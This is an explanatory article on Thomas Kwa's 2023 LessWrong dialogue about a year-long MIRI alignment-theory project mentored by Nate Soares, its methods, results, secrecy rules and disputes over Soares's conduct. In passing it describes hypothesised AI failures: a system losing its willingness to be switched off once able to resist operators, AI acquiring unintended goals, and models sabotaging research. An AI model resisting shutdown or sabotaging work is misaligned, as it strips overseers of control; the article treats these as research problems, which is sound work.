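# Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience: the October 2023 LessWrong dialogue

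## What was the project, and how did the dialogue come about?

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa, Raemon and colleagues, is a dialogue published on 2 October 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is about a small team that spent about a year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want. Nate Soares, who led MIRI for most of that time, mentored the team. Kwa, one of the team's first members, was disappointed with the output and tried to work out what had gone wrong. Three teammates joined the conversation and partly agreed with him.

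### MIRI and its vocabulary

MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. In a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), said it works on the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI systems safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it, and his views still strongly influence its strategy. The dialogue mentions him mainly as someone who thinks and talks like Soares; Kwa had little contact with him.

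Soares was a software engineer at Google before he came to MIRI. The institute's *Our Team* page credits him with most of its technical agenda on agent foundations, including the 2014 overview paper. He became executive director in May 2015, when his predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, left for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). He had held the post for more than seven years when the project began.

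Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what goals, beliefs and planning are in any capable agent, including kinds nobody has built. Researchers hope that understanding these things will let people build such agents safely. Much of the work can be done without a trained neural network. For example, a researcher might define a toy agent on paper and ask whether its goal stays the same after it learns a better description of the world.

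Deconfusion turns a vague conceptual puzzle into a question precise enough to work on. In the dialogue, Kwa described Soares's method, which starts with two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible. The researcher then goes through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict is resolved. Kwa gave an example from another research group: theorems show that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to establish what they want, yet anyone who watches someone do a task gets a fair idea of their goal.

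The sharp left turn is Soares's hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalise much further than its alignment. He argued for it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive, which served that end well enough. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they did not adopt spreading them as a goal, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar of an AI that becomes competent far outside its training. He argued that many kinds of training push a system towards accurate and useful thinking, because the same lessons are useful everywhere, but nothing of comparable strength pulls its objectives towards those its makers had in mind. For example, a system that had learned to let its operators switch it off might lose that trait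 just when it became able to resist them.

In a follow-up post, Soares went through current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem, which is close to where the team began. The hypothesis is still disputed. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and tries to reconcile the two.

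### The team

Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research under experienced mentors. Jeremy Gillen joined in May, after working with Larsen on a project on similar topics. The group was junior. Barnett had a master's degree, though in physics, and according to Kwa nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience.

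Kwa worked full time until March 2023 and quarter time from then until September. He cut his hours because he had concluded that the project was not yielding enough concrete problems. His reduced hours affect how much weight his account deserves, because he is the most critical of the four team members in the dialogue and was working only quarter time in the months when, according to Barnett and Gillen, Soares's guidance became clearer and more useful. Kwa said that Hebbar and Gillen had more meetings with Soares than he did.

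The word "former" fits some of these people better than others. Kwa was looking for new projects with other collaborators, but Hebbar wrote on 23 September 2023 that he was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June and was still somewhat excited about it. Gillen planned to explore two problems that had come up only the month before. Barnett was stepping back to work out what he believed, including whether technical alignment was too hard and it would be better to work on communications and politics.

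### Whose project was it?

Kwa joined because Hebbar impressed him. He said in the dialogue that he was betting on an unlikely but very large payoff from Hebbar's work with Soares, and he had several ideas of what it might be. If everyone else trying to understand cognition was going about it badly, the team might do it properly and get more than a fifth of the way to an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). Soares might understand ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, turned out to be thinking about them already. The team might also publish a clear account of Soares's views, which Kwa thought Soares communicated badly. Or its members might just become much better at alignment research, which Kwa thought came closest to happening.

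Soares remembered the beginning as much less hopeful. Hebbar showed him some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn, and Soares found the arguments unconvincing but more concrete than what he usually saw. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some of his friends. Soares was happy to give money but reluctant to give much attention, so Hebbar proposed occasional attention instead, and they gave it what Soares called "a sad/grudging shot". He added that his memory might be off after a year.

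Soares gave more detail in comments that LessWrong later moved to a separate post, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* (2023). The plan was for him to work directly with Hebbar, who got a budget to hire other people. Soares regarded those hires as "expressly Vivek's employees". At first he did not intend to work with them, and he told Hebbar that he was pessimistic about working with some of them. But Hebbar would ask whether one of his hires could join a call, and Kwa, who already knew Soares from technical conversations the previous March, was the first to join. The team first met Soares in person as a group in December 2022. Over some months, the calls turned into sessions with everybody in one room and Soares giving feedback on everyone's work. By his account, there was never a clear moment when he took on a team.

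Soares has an interest in this version because it presents what might look like careless mentoring as the expected downside of a compromise. He was open about this, writing that without the context, much of what went badly looks like a series of unforced errors. Still, other evidence supports it. Kwa's forum profile described his job as alignment research with "Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI". Kwa also acknowledged that Soares had warned beforehand that he would have limited availability, and he introduced Soares's reply as important context.

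Kwa and Soares mostly agree on the facts but differ on what the project was for. Kwa was sure that the team would not have done better without Soares, because the entire point was to understand Soares's views and research style and to bet on them. On their own, they would have been one more group of junior researchers facing a very hard subject. Soares objected that the hopes driving the project were not his. The two descriptions may both be right, but they fit together awkwardly, because the team had set out to absorb Soares's way of thinking and he had agreed to take part only reluctantly and some of the time.

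The team also met on an unusual schedule, talking with Soares for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Over a year, with eight or nine such weeks, that comes to roughly 170 hours if they met five days a week and 240 if they met seven. A commenter in the *Related Discussion* thread put the total above 200. Spread evenly, that would be three to five hours a week, which is a lot of time from a reluctant mentor. Kwa objected to the gaps and would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more of a burden on him.

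Soares's own position changed during the project. According to *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (MIRI, 2023), Bourgon took over the senior post on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June, and Soares became president. The formal handover came about three months before the project ended in September, so it cannot have been a response to the dialogue. One commenter first placed it shortly after the project ended, an easy mistake because MIRI had not yet updated its website, but then corrected this. Soares described the change as largely a recognition of the status quo, because Bourgon had been running the institute day to day for years.

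In the same announcement, MIRI ranked technical research below public communication among its priorities for 2023. Soares added that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. The team was therefore learning a demanding kind of theory while MIRI's leaders were beginning to place their hopes elsewhere.

### How the text came about

Kwa had been meaning to write about the project but could not get started. LessWrong was trying out a feature that lets users publish a conversation as a post, and two facilitators from the site, Raemon and Bird Concept, offered to interview him. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) lists Bird Concept as an author under the name jacobjacob. Bird Concept opened the interview on 6 September 2023 by asking when Kwa had been at MIRI, who he had worked with, and on what problem. Kwa began to answer on 15 September, and most of the interview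 took place that day.

His teammates joined later, starting with Gillen, who came in on 18 September to push back against the tone of Kwa's account. Hebbar left a short note on the 23rd, and the next day Barnett said his view was somewhere between Kwa's and Gillen's. Lucassen and Larsen do not speak in the dialogue. The order had some effect on the result, because Kwa had already written a long list of things he wished had been different and the others were responding to it.

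Kwa worried about being unfair. He told Raemon that he felt annoyed or angry, though he didn't resent Soares much, and offered to correct anything his feelings had led him to misrepresent. On 26 September he added that he still endorsed everything he had said.

The participants wrote the dialogue without Soares and then contacted him, and Kwa posted Soares's reply on 27 September. Soares warned that he had only skimmed the beginning and a few of the responses, so his reply is weak as an answer to particular complaints but better evidence of how the arrangement began, which he knew first-hand.

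Bird Concept, who disclosed also being a co-author, then curated the post, which is how LessWrong's moderators select posts for a wider readership. Part of the appeal was that the dialogue presented the team members' different views without forcing them into a single account.

One comment thread was about what it was like to work with Soares, and people from outside the project, including a former operations contractor, added their own bad experiences. Kwa felt that these comments were crowding out the questions he wanted to discuss, such as whether policies on infohazards (ideas that could do harm by spreading) slow research down, and how new researchers can stop flailing. On 7 October a moderator moved the comments to the *Related Discussion* post. The moderator also somewhat regretted the curation, because the site normally avoids giving community politics that kind of prominence.

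Soares's fuller account of how he funded Hebbar and drifted into working with the rest was moved to the second post along with the complaints, so people who read only the dialogue see him as someone who skimmed it and sent back a few paragraphs.

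## What did the team work on, and what did it produce?

In the dialogue, Barnett recalled that the team began by taking various AI alignment research agendas, asking how each would fail, usually because of the sharp left turn, and looking for ways around the failure. They loosely planned to finish by writing a sharp-left-turn counterpart to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training can produce an AI that pursues goals of its own. Barnett thought the early work had some success but was nothing exceptional. The members did not yet understand Soares's models and were still thinking about alignment in the mainstream way.

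They then tried to learn Soares's worldview, which changed what they researched. As Barnett understood him, Soares thinks that people must understand cognition before they can see how an AI will fail, and that understanding it is almost the only way to build a safe AGI. The team ended up studying what Kwa called idealised forms of consequentialist cognition, meaning how an agent that chooses actions for their outcomes would reason, leaving aside the details of any real system. For most of the year, they would take up a problem and drop it after a few days to a few months because they found it intractable or not what they really wanted.

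Barnett later got the impression that Soares had seen cognition as the goal from the beginning. Barnett did not remember it that way, and he thought the team would have picked different and better problems early on if it had known. He guessed that Soares either wanted to test their research taste by having them find good directions on their own, or thought that telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett found the test partly fair but would have liked Soares to be open about it. On whether telling people what to do goes badly, he wrote that "you can tell people to do things and sometimes they will do them". Soares did not address these guesses in his short reply in the dialogue.

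By Barnett's account, the team often lost months to work that Soares did not see as promising. The work improved sharply around June 2023, when the members understood what Soares wanted from them and began to learn specific research methods. Barnett called this too little, too late, since the project had about three months left. Gillen joined late and saw little of the period that Barnett regretted most.

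### Two intuitions in tension

The main method the team learned was deconfusion. Kwa split it into finding the conflicting intuitions and then examining them, and said that a researcher alternates between these steps until the puzzle slowly turns into theory and testable hypotheses.

Kwa thought that decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, might have developed in response to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds a small sum, and the other holds a million dollars only if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. The contents are fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always yields more than taking one. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, therefore recommends taking both. But people who follow this advice predictably miss the million, and it seems wrong that rational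 people should predictably lose. Kwa thought people resolved this by coming to care more about choosing in a way that does well than about following principles that sound rational. He was not sure of the history, and he did not endorse the resulting theories, which nobody had fully formalised.

Kwa wrote that he never got the first step and did not know how Soares did it. When teammates tried to share their intuitions, he found the intuitions either dumb or inscrutable. He felt much more competent at the second step, which he considered more or less normal research, though harder than average because researchers have few examples of the systems they are trying to understand.

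Kwa got stuck, for example, on a practice exercise about free will. In it, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and does not swerve. Asher feels able to swerve, but could not have done so if the universe is deterministic. To Kwa, this looked like a confusion about the word "could" rather than an exciting conflict.

In a later comment he explained why it is a mistake to stop there. "Could" might mean that Asher feels able to drive off the cliff, or that Asher will drive off it if one runs the deterministic universe forward. Picking one definition and declaring a winner ignores one of the intuitions. If someone instead says that each side is right under its own definition, they lose the conflict between the intuitions, which was the only clue. Kwa compared both responses to arguing about whether a taco is a sandwich. A person in the right frame of mind would keep both intuitions long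 enough to lay out the assumptions behind each. That might lead them to Yudkowsky's position on free will and then to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its own decision procedure.

A commenter replied that Kwa needed a third sense of "could", in which Asher *counterfactually* could drive off the cliff. This supports Kwa's warning, because his two definitions left out the sense that a decision theory needs. An agent comparing its options has to suppose itself taking each of them, including the ones it will not take. Another commenter objected to the set-up, arguing that nobody can find out by reflection whether the universe is deterministic, and that it would also be consistent to say Asher could have swerved because the universe is not deterministic.

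### Gillen's agent

Raemon asked for an example of deconfusion that had worked, and Gillen gave one he considered fairly typical. Gillen wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more accurate beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant.

He started with an agent whose picture of the world is a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. If the goal refers to a variable for whether there is coffee in a cup, the agent can replace a crude account of how coffee gets into cups with a detailed one, and the goal still refers to the same variable. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of learning, each hypothesis is a complete and separate account of the world, so a goal stated in terms of one hypothesis may have no counterpart in the next. Bayes nets can overlap and share variables, though Gillen said that this protects the goal only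 "kinda, sometimes".

Barnett then noticed that the agent could not plan to gather evidence. Looking in a cupboard, for example, is useful only if the agent expects to act differently depending on what it finds, so it has to predict its own later beliefs and choices. Gillen and his colleagues worked through a few examples and changed the model until it seemed workable. But the agent now had to model its own future planning, which was a harder problem than the one they had fixed. They kept proposing patches, working out what each implied in concrete cases, and finding what was broken.

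This led them back to two older lines of MIRI research. Vingean reflection is about how an agent can trust a successor or future self whose exact decisions it cannot work out in advance. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. An agent that models its own future planning needs something like both, because it could in principle calculate what it will decide later, but only by doing all of the later planning now. Gillen said that the team had unintentionally run into a motivation for some of this earlier work, and that he came away understanding and respecting it more.

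The models were mostly paper sketches of agents with unlimited computing power, though the agents' worlds were usually small enough that the team could have programmed them. Gillen's main bottleneck was making a model concrete. Problems tended to look minor and fixable until he had a version small enough to work through by hand, and it was hard to simplify a model that far without losing the intuition he was after. He acknowledged that the exercise gave him no insights that were new to others and left many problems unfixed. It is a modest example of success, and is evidence of learning more than of research output.

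### Why so many proposals failed

Kwa said two themes kept coming up: metacognition, and making sure a system's concepts keep the meanings its designers want. He believed a number of proposals failed because of them, but he did not name the proposals and said he was not very involved in this part of the work.

The second theme is the one behind the Bayes-net agent. In a later forum comment, Gillen described it as making sure that a goal specification stays the same while the agent's model of the world changes. For example, an agent whose goal is to make diamonds might learn a new physics in which nothing exactly matches its old concept of a diamond. Its goal would then have to refer to something in the new physics, and its designers' original instructions may not specify what that should be.

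Metacognition makes this worse because the agent can also change itself. Kwa wrote that, in the worst case, an agent that reflects might be taken over by subagents, rewrite all its concepts in a more efficient language, or invent a branch of moral philosophy that changes its priorities. A proposal that fixes such an agent's goal but assumes that its concepts and way of planning won't change will fail. Kwa also suspected that reflection is closely tied to being good at science, which would make it hard for designers to leave out. A team member gave the example of the Apollo programme, whose scientists would probably have failed without being able to examine and improve their own research methods.

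Kwa thought the full problem was out of reach for now, and he wanted people to solve whatever parts they could. A commenter asked for a complete list of the ways reflection could go wrong. The same team member answered that they had tried to make a big list early on, then gradually shifted to building concrete models. This person was less worried about a dozen separate problems than about the lack of any mathematical understanding of metacognition, if there is a mathematical structure to find.

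### The side projects and the missing concrete problems

Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with readable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy.) The other was to understand how neural networks do style transfer, such as redrawing a photograph as a painting. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he was not very excited about either and had only meant that he could imagine them not being totally useless.

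Soares remembered much the same exchange. He recalled that Kwa kept asking how to learn abstract skills by studying the weights of "GPT-2.5 small", a joking name for a small language model. Soares could not see how this would help, but he told Kwa to go ahead if he felt he had something to learn, because he was also trying to teach Kwa how to follow his own curiosity. Kwa tried it and reported that it felt fake. So Kwa had mistaken Soares's permission for a recommendation, and he spent months working on it intermittently.

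The team also did some work on symbolic AI, the older approach that builds reasoning out of explicit rules. They studied SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, well enough to write the standard modern algorithm from scratch. Kwa thought they should have looked at other descendants of symbolic AI too, and he still had no good idea why most of the original efforts had failed. Gillen agreed that the team sometimes neglected past literature, but said he had also spent too long on irrelevant papers when he should have worked on the problem.

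Gillen found Kwa's complaint about the shortage of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. He thought they had done this successfully quite a number of times. Kwa had already conceded that being "spoon-fed" computer science problems, as he would have liked, did not fit well with a project about deconfusion. He replied that the problems were too hard to learn on, since someone practising a skill should probably succeed at least half the time and they were succeeding less often than that. He also took the shortage as a sign that the project was progressing too slowly, and he was having less fun.

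Hebbar did not feel the shortage. His problem was far from formally defined, but it felt concrete enough to work on, and he thought he was more comfortable than Kwa with problems that depend on an intuitive sense of the goal. He added that one person can have enough of that sense to make progress without being able to convey it to anyone else. This seems the best explanation of the disagreement, since it allows both of them to be right about their own experience. It also makes teamwork difficult, because the other members can't work on a problem that only one of them understands.

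Soares thought something was off about the complaint but had trouble saying what. He wrote that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with small experiments on a language model, he would have been doing them. That explains why he had no such problems to hand out, but it does not answer Kwa's point that beginners need easier problems.

### What they had to show for it

The paper on the sharp left turn never appeared. When Raemon asked about it, Kwa said the team had thought a bit about when capabilities generalise further than alignment, but that its thoughts were not groundbreaking. He had also come to doubt that the sharp left turn is a well-defined way for an AI to fail. He described it as the observation that capabilities will sometimes generalise further than alignment under certain conditions, such as when only a shallow overseer enforces the alignment, combined with the prediction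 that practical AGI designs will very likely meet such conditions. Soares's original post, which he had once found vague and confusing, now felt natural to him, but he put the chance that it is basically true at less than 80%.

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output but thought he had learned to reason more concretely about cognition. Gillen called his experience strongly positive and said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, but he called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Barnett was disappointed with the research, but he felt like much less of an idiot about alignment and could now partly predict why Soares would reject a proposal. Hebbar gave no overall verdict but said the direction he was pursuing would not have existed without Soares's mentorship.

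They agree that they solved little and learned a lot. The learning is harder to check because the only evidence for it is their own account. Kwa also pointed out a confounder: over the same year, the whole field had acquired more concrete research directions than ever before.

### What the members did next

Four months after the dialogue, Barnett and Gillen published *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (2024), a long argument that resembles Soares's. They start from AI that can do science on the scale of curing cancer. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, and the obstacles along the way are new and varied, so the AI must be able to choose actions for their results. It must also keep learning, so it will change after training. Training shapes behaviour, but many different goals fit the same behaviour, so the AI will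 probably end up with a goal nobody intended. They also expect that attempts to get useful work out of it safely will fail.

Barnett and Gillen compare their argument to Soares's post on the sharp left turn and say they try to stay closer to how people actually develop AI. They thank Soares, Kwa, Lucassen and Larsen for discussion and feedback. In a passage on what safe AI would require, *Without fundamental advances* calls for new mathematics to keep a system stable while it learns and reflects, the two difficulties that had made the team's proposals fail. This passage is the closest thing to the missing paper, but Barnett and Gillen do not say that it came out of the project.

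Gillen gave a different reason for writing the 2024 report. He had once believed, and told an audience learning about alignment, that language models would stay safe if developers added only a little reinforcement learning. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he explained that he had hoped the report would be a good reference for why this was wrong, but he thought it ended up trying to do too many other things. In the replies, a commenter accepted that very capable systems must be able to pursue goals but doubted that they must have one fixed goal in every context. Gillen answered that shifting goals are unstable. For example, a person who drops everything at the sight of ice cream gets less done, notices this and tries to change. The argument depends heavily on how strong the pressure to change would be in an AI, which Gillen said would vary from case to case.

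Gillen's later work stayed close to the team's subject. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, which he posted in January 2025, is about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. It proposes describing a goal in many redundant ways and holding some of the descriptions back as a test. An agent asked for coffee might plan only for a hot cup on the desk, then check whether the plan would also keep the building quiet and its energy use normal. If the plan fails the test, the agent's goal becomes shutting down. Gillen set aside the stability of the agent's world model, which his Bayes-net agent was meant to secure.

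Kwa also wrote about Goodhart's law. His forum profile includes *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* from May 2023, when he was working quarter time at MIRI, and a post from a year later on the same theme in reinforcement learning. The dates overlap with the project, but the profile does not connect the posts to it.

Hebbar gave the most explicit acknowledgement in *Operationalizing FDT*, from March 2026, where he thanked Kwa and Gillen for recent discussion and Soares for "related discussions long ago". He did not mention the project, but the post addresses the problem about "could" that the team had practised on. Hebbar considers a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a perfect predictor will rescue only if the traveller will pay once in town. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1, so a traveller whose decision procedure outputs "pay" gets 999, and one whose procedure outputs "don't" gets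 nothing. But a traveller who has reached town already knows the rescue happened, so paying looks like a pure loss. Hebbar concluded that to pay without a prior commitment, the agent must "forget" every fact that depends on its decision before comparing the options.

This requires an account of which logical facts depend on which others. One of Hebbar's candidates rewinds to a time before the agent knew the fact in question. It does this using logical induction, which Gillen had returned to because of the Bayes-net agent. Hebbar's procedure still starts with an intuitive guess about the dependencies, and he noted that a proper formalisation would have to eliminate this step.

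By 2026 most of the team had moved to more empirical or political work. Kwa did interpretability research at MIRI, then worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and is now on OpenAI's technical staff. According to their MATS profiles, Vivek Hebbar and James Lucassen are both at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In 2025 Hebbar posted about when training changes a model's goals and how to stop models from sabotaging research. Barnett, who had wondered in the dialogue whether to turn to politics, works on MIRI's technical governance team. Gillen has stayed closest to agent foundations, working independently on how to keep an agent's goal fixed while its picture of the world changes.

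## How did mentorship and secrecy affect the work?

The team members had joined to learn how Soares thinks. By Kwa's account, this was hard because Soares was difficult to talk to and kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the people he was mentoring.

### What the mentoring was like

In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa began his list of regrets with communication. He described Soares as very disagreeable and as someone who changes basically nothing about his behaviour for social reasons. Kwa said Soares would state a far from obvious opinion about alignment in the tone other people use to say that grass is green, and then not really explain it.

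Kwa also thought that Soares had a different ontology from everyone else and often used odd analogies. For example, some of the team's early proposals involved training an AI to have a property that would help with alignment, and Soares saw that the AI would not learn the property well. He told Kwa that someone could train him to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, and he still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. His point seems to be that a trainee can fall far short even with the right training target. Kwa found the analogy unhelpful.

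Soares's distress probably hurt the work more. He became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, and Kwa thought this had conditioned the team to express less disagreement. Kwa disagreed with Soares's picture of the world on a number of points and guessed Soares could talk him out of about a third of them. But he was too afraid to bring them all up, and he expected Soares would stop talking to him out of despair if he did. So Kwa probably missed some arguments that would have changed his mind, and Soares probably didn't hear some of Kwa's objections.

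Barnett agreed with much of this. He called Soares brilliant but said they often talked past each other because they used different concepts. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, he described asking a question and getting a rant that made him feel dumb for asking. It often seemed to him that Soares was answering the dumbest version of what someone had said. Barnett conceded that the questions often did turn out to be confused, as one would expect in deconfusion work, but he thought Soares could have given basically the same feedback without making anyone feel bad. He felt rough after bad days and extremely relieved after good ones. Their conversations about anything other than alignment were good, and often fun and kind.

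Even so, Barnett would probably join the project again. He credited Soares's mentoring with most of what he had learned and said he was grateful for it. He thought a somewhat painful environment could be worth it if Soares's view of alignment is correct and there is no other way to learn it. But he wasn't convinced the meetings had to be so hard.

Gillen was much more positive, calling the advice on research methods in the last few months "incredibly valuable". Soares would look at the team's work, point out when it was going wrong, and tell them what to watch for to avoid similar mistakes. Gillen estimated that communication problems had slowed the project by about a factor of two, but he thought Soares had done a good job given his goals. Gillen arrived in May, when his teammates could already tell him what to expect, and he described himself as unusually compatible with Soares's style.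 His experience is good evidence that the mentoring could work, but weaker evidence about how it went for people without those advantages.

Despite his complaints, Kwa did not think the team would have had better prospects without Soares. He would have liked to keep Soares as mentor, but with more frequent meetings and less secrecy.

### The rules on sharing

Kwa said the team kept its work secret because Soares and Yudkowsky have a mindset that is good for both alignment and capabilities. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, the mindset might spread among them and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. The project therefore had one circle of people who could talk freely. Team members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the circle, but could share their own at their discretion.

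Team members had trouble telling which ideas were their own. Bird Concept asked Kwa what would happen if Soares offered a strange, abstract way of looking at something and a team member used it to work out something new about agents, since the insight would then be partly Soares's. Kwa said this had been a real problem. The team was there to absorb Soares's mindset, which the secrecy rules were meant to contain, so almost anything a member thought of might fall under the rules. Before sharing an idea, the team would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it touched on and which it had come from. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

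Soares also withheld from the team most of his object-level models, meaning his concrete ideas about the problem itself. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but reasoned that good researchers could do good work without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. The team had set out to characterise the sharp left turn, and a year later Kwa still hadn't heard some of Soares's explanations of why it would happen.

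Bird Concept was reminded of the film *Oppenheimer*, in which General Groves divides up the atomic bomb work so that no one can piece together the whole plan. Bird Concept had heard similar complaints from past MIRI employees. Kwa had too, but he thought his team's situation was different because nobody had given it a well-defined piece of the problem. It had to solve some part from scratch, without Soares's models. He wasn't sure that full access to those models would have made the project more successful, but he thought it would have improved the odds.

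### How likely was a leak to matter?

By September 2023 Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. A commenter on the dialogue asked what evidence the team had been working from, since this was "an extraordinary thing to believe". Kwa replied that Soares believed it most, and then gave a rough calculation.

For the worry to come true, the mindset has to be useful for capabilities and it has to spread. Kwa put the chance that it is useful at 15%. In its favour, MIRI had already invented unusual things such as logical induction, and many of the team felt they had learned a lot. But he found it very unclear what to compare the mindset with, and suggested starting from how often ways of thinking move from a niche field to a large one. If it was useful, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and 50% if they talked to lots of people but didn't publish. Earlier in the project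 he had been more confident in some of the methods and would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%. Multiplying the two chances gives the overall risk:

| Chance that the mindset is useful | Risk if the team is careful | Risk if the team talks to lots of people |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Kwa's later view) | about 2% | 7.5% |
| 45% (his earlier view) | about 7% | 22.5% |

Kwa concluded that the danger was unlikely but not extraordinary, and warned that all his numbers were very rough. On these figures, being careful lowered the risk by about 5 percentage points, or by about 16 on his earlier view. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much the secrecy hindered the work, and he estimated neither.

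He did explain why the team had taken the risk seriously. An inexperienced team is unlikely to have a big success. If sharing its ideas brings a 15% chance of a big boost to capabilities whether or not the project succeeds, the project could easily do more harm than good in expectation.

In the dialogue, Kwa also argued that the team's lack of success favored openness. Because they were stuck, their ideas were probably not very dangerous, and they had more to gain from mentorship. He thought they were unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once, so they could have worked in public until they started getting impressive results and then gone private. This might protect a particular discovery, but it would not help much if the hazard is the mindset, which would already have spread by the time they went private.

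Soares replied that he thinks he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, which is very different from being confident that any of them works. He added that most ideas don't work. This belief is more modest than the one the commenter had challenged, but it can still justify some caution. For example, if someone has twenty independent ideas, each with a 1% chance of working, there is about an 18% chance that at least one works.

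Soares also said that the team had misunderstood the agreement. He had made it with Hebbar, and the others' privacy obligations were to Hebbar and Hebbar's best judgement, not to Soares. He said he had tried to tell the whole team this on various occasions, but acknowledged that he might not have got it across. Kwa had called the restriction on Soares's ideas a precondition of working with him. In an edit, Kwa added that Soares had demanded it only in a couple of cases, and that the team had otherwise preferred to get Soares's input because his models differed from theirs. The team therefore seems to have followed a stricter rule than Soares thought he had set, and if so, poor communication was responsible for some of the problems caused by secrecy.

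Gillen found the requirements basically reasonable. A commenter who partly defended them pointed out that people can choose not to work with Soares if they find the terms too burdensome. The commenter had also heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were fairly paralysing for some people.

In the other thread, a commenter questioned Barnett's statement that basically nobody outside MIRI has its picture of the alignment problem. The commenter argued that people who claim that only they understand something have a poor track record. They added that a way of framing the problem is very unlikely to be dangerous to reveal, and that other people could find mistakes in it if MIRI explained it. Another commenter doubted that secrecy was the obstacle, having got a relatively good grasp of the view from discussions MIRI published in 2021 and 2022. This commenter suspected that the rest was hard to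 convey without working together.

The team got an outside opinion from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, but only shortly before the dialogue. According to Kwa, Shlegeris pointed out enough problems with their research, and with their account of how it would eventually help, that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa considered the delay a downside of the team's caution. The main problem was that their ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. This undermined Kwa's original hope that everyone else was studying cognition badly. It also weakens the case for secrecy, because ideas similar to those of other computer scientists are less likely to give an AI company anything new. Shlegeris does not take part in the dialogue, so this is only Kwa's summary of his criticisms.

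### The thread about Soares's conduct

During the interview, Raemon suggested that people's inconvenient traits are often closely tied to their valuable ones, and described treating Soares as more or less a fixed resource. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, objected that this meant no longer holding people with power and status to ordinary standards. Other people then described their own experiences, and these comments became most of *Related Discussion*.

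Turner had talked with Soares one to one, in person, for an hour and a half in July 2022. Turner wrote that he felt bulldozed, and that the conversation killed his excitement for engaging with MIRI's circle and punctured his excitement for alignment theory. According to Turner's notes and emails, Soares repeatedly said that he had not yet ruled out some uncharitable hypothesis about how Turner was reasoning. Soares later apologised for not warning him. In the thread, Soares wrote that an onlooker would have described him as visibly frustrated, raising his voice and "being mean in various of his replies".

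Kurt Brown worked in office operations at MIRI as a contractor from September 2017 to June 2018. He described Soares as "mean and scary" towards operations staff and said Soares got away with angry outbursts over small things, such as late groceries and the choice of lunch catering. Brown's duties included inflating Soares's bicycle tyres, and Soares once got a flat on the road. When Brown tried to explain that he had been having trouble with the pump, Soares snapped "Learn!" and, in Brown's words, stormed out of the room. Brown mostly wanted new staff to know what to expect, and said he would have declined the job if someone had told him.

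Soares apologised to Brown and said the reports sounded accurate but left out some context. As he remembered it, the operations team was experimenting with doing extra tasks for people and had asked for suggestions. He said he had struggled with being told that things would be done by a certain time when they weren't. He had not wanted Brown to quit, he said, and a gentle request to take the matter to a manager would have been a better response. Brown thought this explanation also left out context, and he worried that Soares's calm replies would mislead readers about how Soares had behaved at the office.

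Jacob Steinhardt, who has managed many researchers, said he was not close to the situation and was going by what Kwa and Brown had written. He considered the behaviour they described far outside any norms he would endorse. One of his reasons was that leaders are much less likely to get useful feedback when people are afraid to cross them. Kwa, for example, had disagreements he did not voice.

Soares did not accept that he was breaking the community's norms. He thought people have different conversational norms and each side was violating some that the other considered basic, though he said he bore more of the responsibility because he was more senior. Turner called this "preposterous".

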